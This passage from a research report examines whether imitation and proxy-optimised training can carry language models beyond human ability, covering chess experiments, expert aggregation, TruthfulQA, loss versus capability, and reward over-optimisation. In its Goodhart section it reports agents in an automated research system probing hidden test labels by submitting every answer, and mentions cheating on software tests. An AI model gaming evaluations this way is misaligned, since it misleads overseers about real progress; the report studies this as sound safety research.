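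At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player whose games they were trained on. The advantage depended on the low temperature, as the proof predicted. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Compared with temperature 1, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 gained an average of 2.15 percentage points in its estimated chance of winning, but more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a key moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

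The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Stronger players would then share more of their weaknesses, and a majority vote can't remove shared weaknesses. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the collections with higher rating limits, but a comparison of three collections is weak evidence for the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A rating of 1500 is far below that of full-strength Stockfish, so the result doesn't refute titotal's forecast.

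Averaging many people's answers gives the correct one even if most of them are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people, places and relations, and simulated experts who each knew only part of it. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, a small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts made their mistakes independently of one another, so the correct answer was usually still the most common one.

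### Combining what different people know

Real people's mistakes are seldom independent, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, because people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do well if the people who write most about a subject are the ones who understand it. Cunningham calls this specialisation. A model that predicts the typical answer will then answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.

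For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model which reproduces their combined answers can beat both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

Here r_a is the quality of expert a's answers to a question, g_a is the probability that a text on that question comes from expert a, and the average runs over the test questions. Suppose an engineer is right about bridges 90% of the time and about plants 40% of the time, and a botanist has the reverse accuracies. On a test with equal numbers of bridge and plant questions, each scores 65%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from that text at temperature 1 scores 80%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model scores 50%, which is worse than either expert.

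In the simulated world, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct knowledge of just 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

In these cases, at least one person knows the answer. Cunningham also describes how a model could answer a question that nobody in its data can answer. In his formal model, the answer to a question is a weighted sum of its features:

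$$a = w_1q_1+w_2q_2+w_3q_3$$

Each feature q is either 1 or −1, and the weights w are facts about the world that people learn by observing answers. Suppose a is how far a bridge sags in millimetres, q_1 is always 1, q_2 indicates whether the deck is heavy or light, and q_3 indicates whether a lorry is on it. One engineer has measured a sag of 8 mm for a heavy deck with a lorry and 4 mm for a light deck with a lorry, so she knows how much the deck contributes but not the lorry. A second engineer has measured 8 mm for a heavy deck with a lorry and 6 mm for a heavy deck without one, so he knows only the lorry's contribution. Neither can work out the sag of a light deck without a lorry, but a model trained on both sets of measurements can, because the formula gives 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 mm.

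The calculation depends on the effects adding up, which Cunningham's model assumes. A real network may not find the right way to combine two people's knowledge. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that need two facts from different experts. For example, a question might ask where the designer of a bridge was born, when one expert knows only who designed it and another knows only where that person was born. A language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Training on more varied phrasings raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

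Cunningham's formal model also has less favourable results. If one person records everything they have observed, the computer ends up with that person's beliefs, including the errors. If the person records only some of it, the computer generally does worse than the person on questions outside the record. If two people write about everything, including subjects they don't know, the computer learns something like the average of their beliefs and does worse than each person on the questions that person knows best.

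How much these routes matter depends on how far beyond people a model has to get. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person overall and the best person on each question. Averaging and specialisation can be enough for all but the last. Matching a competent person over a range of tasks is easier still, and even Silver and Sutton think imitation can often achieve it. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence of imitators beating people, but he noted that many benchmarks treat human answers as correct, so they couldn't have detected it.

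### Text as a record of the world

Some text contains more information about the world than its writers understood. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* takes an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. They note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that has to predict how each history continues could lower its loss by working out how the disease progresses, even though no doctor has done so.

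Cunningham makes a similar point with a hypothetical example from astronomy. In it, people record the positions of the planets for years without noticing a cycle. A model better suited to finding cycles might learn it from the records, but whether it showed this ability would depend on the wording of the prompt. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would answer as the people in its data would, without using the cycle. But given the opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would continue with its own best forecast. Cunningham knew of no clear case of this in a language model.

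*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion, that formal bounds make language models fail at generating scientific data beyond their training distribution. Its argument relies partly on the set of all input-output pairs with non-zero probability in the training data. If we define that set by what people have already written, new discoveries lie outside it, but so does the 2 mm sag of the light bridge. Whether a model can reach an answer that is absent from the data therefore depends on whether the data contain a pattern that leads to it and whether the network finds that pattern.

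Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, try to measure how often this happens. They start from an earlier theory of hallucination, the production of false statements. If many facts appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more that the sample missed. A model whose probabilities reflect this must give some probability to statements it has never seen. The earlier theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. They show that, with high probability,

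$$P(\text{discovery})\;\le\;\beta\,(\hat\mu+\varepsilon)$$

The left-hand side is the expected probability that the model produces a true frontier statement. β is the highest chance that any frontier statement is true, μ̂ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents, and ε covers errors in the model's probabilities and in the sampling. If μ̂ is 20%, β is one half and ε is negligible, at most 10% of the model's statements will be discoveries. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, we should also expect one hallucination for each discovery. If the chance is one in ten, we should expect nine.

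They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. An answer counted as a discovery only if it matched a result that became available after the model's training data ended. In both fields, models made more discoveries when their training sets had more facts that appeared only once. These models evidently produced some correct answers that weren't in their data. But researchers had found the same answers by other means, so the experiment doesn't show a model going beyond what people can do. The bound is a kind of limit, but it rises with the rate of facts that appear exactly once in the training data and doesn't depend on the writers' ability.

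Models trained only on old text allow a similar test on a larger scale. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. If such a model derived a result that scientists first found in 1950, it couldn't be repeating what someone had written, as long as its training data contained no later text.

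The achievements of the most advanced models are weaker evidence on this point. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that such models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But developers now train their leading models on much more than text prediction, so we can't tell from these results how far prediction alone would have taken them.

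### Errors that most writers share

Predicting human text works worst as a proxy when most of the text makes the same mistake. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth. A model that has learned these proportions repeats the myth 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to near 0, which removed scattered blunders in chess, makes the model repeat the myth almost every time.

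In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called such answers "imitative falsehoods" and built a benchmark, TruthfulQA, to measure them. It has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as we would expect if better prediction made them better at reproducing popular mistakes.

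For these questions, step 4 does hold, because the loss favours the common answer over the correct one. But a model that repeats a myth may still have learned the truth from other passages. In the Venus example, the wording of the question determined whether the model used what it had learned about the cycle. Specialisation helps on topics where experts write most of the text, but it does harm on topics such as astrology, where believers write most of it. In October 2023, Cunningham found that GPT-4, when asked about the characteristics of Virgos, listed them as if they were facts.

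Later training has reduced the problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 with pretraining alone did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and that preference training then improved its results considerably. It is harder to tell how much of the problem remains in current models, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and are very likely in the training data. A high score may therefore show only that a model has learned those particular corrections. Preference training also corrects a myth only if the raters know it is false.

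## Does a lower prediction error mean a more capable model?

Next-token loss can keep falling after a model knows more than the people who wrote its training text. But we can't infer how much ability the model gained from the size of the drop alone, because the loss averages over all tokens equally, and some tokens matter far more than others.

### One token in a thousand

Suppose a mathematical proof is 1,000 tokens long and is correct only if one of those tokens is "less" rather than "greater". Model A can't follow the argument, so it gives each word a probability of one half, and its loss on that token is 1 bit. If it also averages 1 bit on the other 999 tokens, its loss on the proof is 1 bit per token. Model B differs from A only in that it follows the argument and gives "less" a probability of 99%. Its loss on that token is only 0.014 bits, and its average loss is 0.999. Model C is no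 better than A at the argument, but it is slightly better at notation and punctuation, and its loss is 0.01 bits lower on each of the other 999 tokens. Its average loss is 0.990.

C has the lowest loss, even though only B correctly predicts which way the inequality goes. B's improvement also lowers the loss, so a model with both improvements would have a lower loss than either B or C. But C's improvement lowers the loss ten times as much, so a network with limited capacity will probably learn notation before it learns to follow proofs.

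The logarithm in the loss partly offsets this, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by one bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore strongly favours removing a model's worst mistakes, even when they affect only single tokens.

### The debate about the last bits

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, two essays used the uneven weighting to argue for building larger models. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, granted that the loss puts much more weight on grammar and spelling than on logical coherence. But he argued that once a model has nearly perfected its grammar and spelling, it can lower its loss further only by improving at subtler things. As a rough illustration, he supposed that simple word statistics take a model halfway to the lowest possible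 loss, and that grammar, staying on topic and logical consistency, in that order, each close half of the remaining gap. Logical consistency would then account for only a sixteenth of the total possible reduction in loss.

The lowest possible loss is the entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains after a model has used every pattern in it. Gao thought a model that reached this loss would write text that nobody could distinguish from a person's.

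Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, described a similar progression in bits per character. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits, and learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5. Vocabulary and punctuation bring it down to 3 or 4, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. Knowing that Janelle is "she" and not "he" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence. Remembering that someone who was alive ten sentences ago shouldn't now be dead lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 bits better than the models of the time, and argued that this gap contained most of what we call intelligence.

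Both writers saw a weakness in the argument. Gao thought the loss would most likely keep falling as models grew, but he wrote that "nobody knows" how close to the entropy would be close enough. Gwern had long found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, because training might take more text than exists, or models might use all their capacity on surface patterns and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 could barely do.

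Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had roughly half of GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have mixed two units. His 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, while the formula behind his 1.73 for GPT-3 gives nats. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter, though the two losses were measured on different collections of text. The correction arguably helps his case, because a smaller fall in loss produced the same gain in ability.

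In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that any affordable reduction in loss would make models much smarter. He accepted that the loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the entropy, and that perfect prediction would require a large share of all human abilities. But he thought most of the abilities people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss too small for ordinary tests to detect.

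His main evidence came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. With 10 to 100 examples in its input, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either this way of testing hid most of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added little. He also pointed out that larger models are better at guessing the task from a prompt, which can look like greater skill at the task itself. After reading tens of thousands of samples, he believed that larger models wrote for longer before lapsing into nonsense, but that the nonsense was just as bad. In one plot summary by GPT-3, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing with Harry Potter's friends.

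Nostalgebraist wrote the draft in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, noting that he no longer fully endorsed it. He had written that sudden jumps in ability were very hard to find, but had since learned of early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in which some abilities appeared abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. He had also learned of a better way to test GPT models, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size.

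The draft predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would amount to little. The contributions that leading models made to research mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence against this prediction, though they don't show what prediction alone can do. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 provides a cleaner comparison. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams with pretraining alone and 74.0% after preference training, so nearly all of this ability came from pretraining. This supports Gao and Gwern on knowledge and short problems. Gao's question about how close is close enough remains open for long arguments, because developers now also use other kinds of training.

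### People predict tokens worse than small models do

Gwern's comparison assumed that people predict text better than models do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two online games. In the first, 60 people worked through random passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Even the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were right only 26% to 32% of the time.

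The players had not studied how the models divide text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though the models stayed ahead. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues had found a similar but smaller gap with a podcast transcript. The combined guesses of 50 people were correct 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

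A single best guess isn't quite what models train on, so the second game estimated perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, meaning that the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A person can't state a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, but can say how much likelier one token is than another. These ratios are enough to recover the probability h that a person gives to the true token y after a context c:

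$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_{x}\frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

The sum runs over every possible token x, including y itself. Suppose the text so far is "the deck can", and a player thinks the next word must be "buckle", "sag" or "fall", with "buckle" twice as likely as "sag" and four times as likely as "fall". The probability of "buckle" is then 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or 57%. To keep the number of questions manageable, Shlegeris and colleagues asked only about tokens generated by GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and corrected for this in the calculation.

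From 1,640 comparisons by 54 people, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. For scale, on another collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of 29 and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, about 12. Shlegeris and colleagues don't claim a precise figure for people. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at giving accurate probabilities, which raises their measured perplexity. The sampling method, however, tends to make any predictor look better than it is.

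People write far more coherent text than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 has a lower loss. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor needs good probabilities for all the plausible ones. Predicting web text can also depend on knowing many obscure names and facts. Matching a person's loss therefore isn't evidence of human-level ability, and the gap that Gwern described can't measure how much intelligence models lacked.

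However, the games may greatly underestimate how well people's brains predict language. Fluent readers seem to anticipate words without trying, but players have to turn that into deliberate guesses on an unfamiliar screen. A model produces its probabilities directly and has been trained only to do that. On this view, the experiment measures how well people play a new game rather than how well their brains predict language.

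Evidence from reading weakens this objection. Oh and Linzen (2026) discuss using language models to explain reading behaviour, which depends partly on the words readers expect. In the last few years, models have become better at predicting the next word but worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than readers do. If so, people's unprompted predictions are also worse than a model's, and a lower loss can make a model less useful for simulating a human reader.

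### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss may be a poor way to compare neural networks with people, who differ from them in many ways, but it is usually a good guide when we compare one network with another, which is why developers rely on it. However, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that two networks can have almost the same loss and different abilities.

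Researchers trained networks to fill in a hidden token in the middle of a sentence, a task similar to next-token prediction. For sentences generated from an artificial grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196. A network trained in the normal way reached a loss of 3.204. Another network of the same size and design, trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks without raising its loss, reached 3.206. The researchers then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure from each network's internal activity.

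| Predictor | Loss | Accuracy on the grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 3.204 | 89.9% |
| Network with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% |

The table of exact probabilities had a perfect loss but the worst result. It gives the right probability for every token, but it doesn't represent the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use. Among networks with practically the same loss, larger ones did better than smaller ones by 2 to 7 percentage points on three kinds of artificial text. Networks also kept improving at the grammar tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

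Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the network's parameters change slightly. Flatter networks did better on the other tasks, and the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss. Ordinary training therefore tends to find the more useful of two networks that predict equally well, which is encouraging for developers.

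The effect matters because two networks with the same loss could respond differently to preference training and checkable rewards. No one knows how large the difference would be for a leading model. Liu and colleagues saw the effect most clearly near the lowest possible loss, which they could approach only with simplified text.

### A simple problem that next-token training doesn't solve

All of those networks reached a low loss. Sometimes a much lower loss is possible, but training doesn't reach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small example in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to show how this can happen.

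Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task on which a model fails to learn good predictions in the first place. They wanted to separate this problem from the more familiar criticism that errors accumulate as a model generates text. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But it has still learned to predict well, and another program could check its output and have it correct mistakes.

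In their task, several arms of numbered points extend from one centre. If the centre is 7, one arm might run 7, 3, 9, 4 and another 7, 8, 2, 6. The model receives all the links in random order (9–4, 7–8, 3–9 and so on), along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the route between them. If the end is 4, the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The route is easy to find by working backwards, because only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and 3 is next to the centre.

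During training, though, the model predicts each point of the correct route from all the earlier correct points. Given 3, it only needs to look up the link 3–9 to predict 9, and it can predict 4 the same way. Only the first choice, between 3 and 8, requires tracing the arm back from its far end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call looking up the next link a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned this shortcut, the later points no longer help it learn the backward search. It has to learn the whole search from one token, and training doesn't reward a search that is partly right.

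Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples, including GPT-2 large and Mamba, which has a different design from the transformers behind most language models. The networks learned their training examples perfectly. On new stars of the same shape, they picked the right arm about as often as chance, which is 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. When given a random first point, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

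The average loss can make this failure look small. Suppose there are five arms and the model has to write a route of ten points. If it gives each arm an equal chance, its loss is 2.3 bits on the first point and almost nothing on the other nine. Its average loss is then 0.23 bits per point, even though it gives the wrong route four times in five.

Two changes to the training helped. Even networks trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the route backwards, because each step was then a single look-up. Hiding the earlier points of the route removed the shortcut. This worked for some of the easier stars, but in most cases the networks couldn't learn even their training examples.

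Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to tasks such as writing stories, where an author may need to plan the backstory before describing the conflict it explains, but they didn't test this. Similarly, an engineer whose report opens with the verdict has to do the reasoning before writing the first word. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that some hard tasks become learnable when the training text spells out the steps before the answer, as many written explanations do.

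Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the wider conclusion. He confirmed that next-token training fails on the standard task even for a star with nine points, but found that each of several small changes makes the task learnable with the same kind of model. These changes are sometimes asking for the route to a point partway along the arm, varying the length of the arms, hiding or replacing some of the earlier points at random, and training on branching trees but testing on stars. Several of them leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that each successful change gives the model easier versions of the search to learn from, because learning to find a two-step route teaches part of what a five-step route requires.

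He also found that some models could identify the right arm's first point but couldn't connect it to the arm's end, which suggests that the hard part is tracing the arm, not planning. He expects richer tasks to suffer less because, unlike this one, they contain easier versions of themselves. But none of his methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and his largest stars had only five arms.

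Other researchers have changed the training objective so that a model has to look further ahead. *Semformer* (2024) adds special tokens in which the model plans the text to come. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) trains models to predict several future tokens, and reports that earlier methods of this kind and some other network designs can solve the star problem. But *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that standard training does no better than chance on the original version of the problem, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still lists such shortcuts among the limitations of next-token prediction.

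The failure on stars differs from the problem in step 4 of the argument for a ceiling because here the loss does give better work a better score. A model that always found the right arm would have a loss near zero. Training doesn't produce such a model, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited examples of the same kind wouldn't help. This form of training therefore has a ceiling on this task. On small stars, Frydenlund raised that ceiling by changing the examples while keeping next-token prediction as the objective.

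## What happens when a model is pushed hard towards an approximate score?

On the star task, training fails to reach a good score. In over-optimisation, by contrast, training raises a model's score on a proxy, but past a certain point the model's work gets worse. Step 4 of the argument for a ceiling then holds for that proxy, and the ceiling is the quality of the model's work at that point.

### Choosing among three answers

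*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a case small enough to calculate by hand, in which a model can answer a request in only three ways. True quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy score is a weighted average of true quality (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%).

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy score |
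|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

For the bridge request, A might identify the missing brace, B might be vague, and C might very confidently blame the handrail, an irrelevant feature. The proxy looks good on the model's ordinary output, where C is so rare that the proxy's correlation with true quality is nearly 0.9. The average quality of that output is 0.743. But C has the highest proxy score. If training pushed the model as far as possible towards this proxy, the model would write only C, and its average quality would fall to 0.4.

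Gans compares only these two extremes. To see what happens between them, let the model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n sampling. (This extension is this report's own arithmetic.) The method picks C if C appears even once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It picks B only if all n answers are B, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it picks A. The expected quality is therefore

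$$Q(n)=0.4\,(1-0.98^n)+0.6\times 0.49^n+0.9\,(0.98^n-0.49^n)=0.4+0.5\times 0.98^n-0.3\times 0.49^n$$

| n | Chance of picking C | Average proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The first few extra samples help because they screen out B. By n = 4 the method rarely picks B, and further samples mostly add chances for C to appear. From n = 19 on, the user would do better taking the model's first answer. The proxy score rises the whole time, so anyone watching only that score would see steady progress.

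Whether this peak is below human level depends on the person we compare it with. If a competent person's explanations have an average quality of 0.82, the model meets that standard only for n from 3 to 8. If the person's average is 0.88, the model never meets it, even though about half its answers have a quality of 0.9. If C's proxy score were corrected from 0.64 to 0.40, the expected quality would pass 0.88 at n = 5 and keep rising towards 0.9.

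### Measuring the peak

To locate such a peak in a real model, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

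As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model π_init, and d is the square root of the model's drift from π_init. The number a reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and b reflects how quickly it stops helping. Each method has its own a and b. For best-of-n sampling, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

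The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples and the gain is 1.25. Halving b doubles the peak gain to 2.5. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the peak gain was higher, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given model size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same small set made no difference.

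Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's errors sooner or more severely. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. However, they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter.

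Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging how often the model's answers beat human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

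The gold model made the original experiment affordable, but it also limits what the results show. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. It leaves out a second error, the difference between what real raters prefer and what is good. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may share errors with one another, in which case a proxy would match a gold model more closely than it would match people.

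One example from the experiment shows how odd the gold model's judgement could be. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, by the proxy's scores, was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in, and it had a gold score of 0.55, though few people would prefer it to the sponge. Results for individual questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The experiment also reports only gains over the starting model, so it doesn't show whether answers at the peak were better or worse than a competent person's.

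### Four ways a score and quality come apart

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. It divides Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, which have different consequences for any limit on how close models can come to human-level intelligence.

A regressional effect arises because choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

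$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer, however high the score gets. Under these assumptions, this regressional effect makes optimization less efficient but doesn't limit how good the answers can get, so it can't explain why the gold score fell.

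*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a recent example from the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system whose agents search for better training methods. Agents ran the same method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten such runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Akhbari calls the downside of such selection an "overfitting tax", which grows with the number of runs a system compares.

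Extremal effects occur when a relationship that holds among ordinary answers does not hold among unusual ones. For example, a reward model might learn from answers of 50 to 300 words, where the longer ones were better, and then give its highest score to a 3,000-word explanation. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They think that extremal effects cause most of the fall in the gold score, and that larger reward models have a smaller b because they score unusual answers more accurately.

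A causal effect occurs when the score depends on something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Padding an answer from 100 words to 200, both ordinary lengths, then raises its score without adding information.

An adversarial effect requires a system that manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Akhbari reports a case from the Automated Alignment Researcher in which agents submitted each possible label for a hidden test example and compared the scores to find the right one. An agent could repeat this to work out the hidden labels one by one and raise its score without getting better at the task. Systems can also cheat on software tests this way.

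### What a drift penalty can and can't do

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the drift penalty in the preference-training objective, whose strength is β. Gans shows that the ideal model under this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^{r/β}, where r is the proxy score. Applied to the three answers, again by this report's own arithmetic, this gives:

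| Penalty strength β | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 |

A strong penalty leaves the model almost unchanged, and a weak one lets C dominate. The best setting gives 0.862, slightly more than best-of-n sampling but short of 0.88. The penalty controls how far the model follows the proxy but adds no information about which answer is better.

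In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove conditions under which a drift penalty can fail completely. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and whether the penalty can fail this way depends on how rare extreme errors are. The probability of light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, falls at least exponentially with their size, while that of heavy-tailed errors falls more slowly, so enormous errors are still rare but much more likely than under light tails.

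Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is one in x³. The starting model then writes an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. A new model that does so once in a hundred times raises the average score by at least 10, with a drift of only 0.15 nats. Errors above a million would give the same gain if they occurred just once in 100,000 answers, and the drift would fall to 0.0003 nats. The model's other answers are the same as before, so its average quality hardly changes. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 once in a hundred times would require a drift of about 5,000 nats, which any serious penalty would prevent.

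Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any drift above zero, some model exceeds that score with less drift. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a model. They think training would more likely increase both the score and the drift, in which case true quality might still improve.

But they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the ideal model grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

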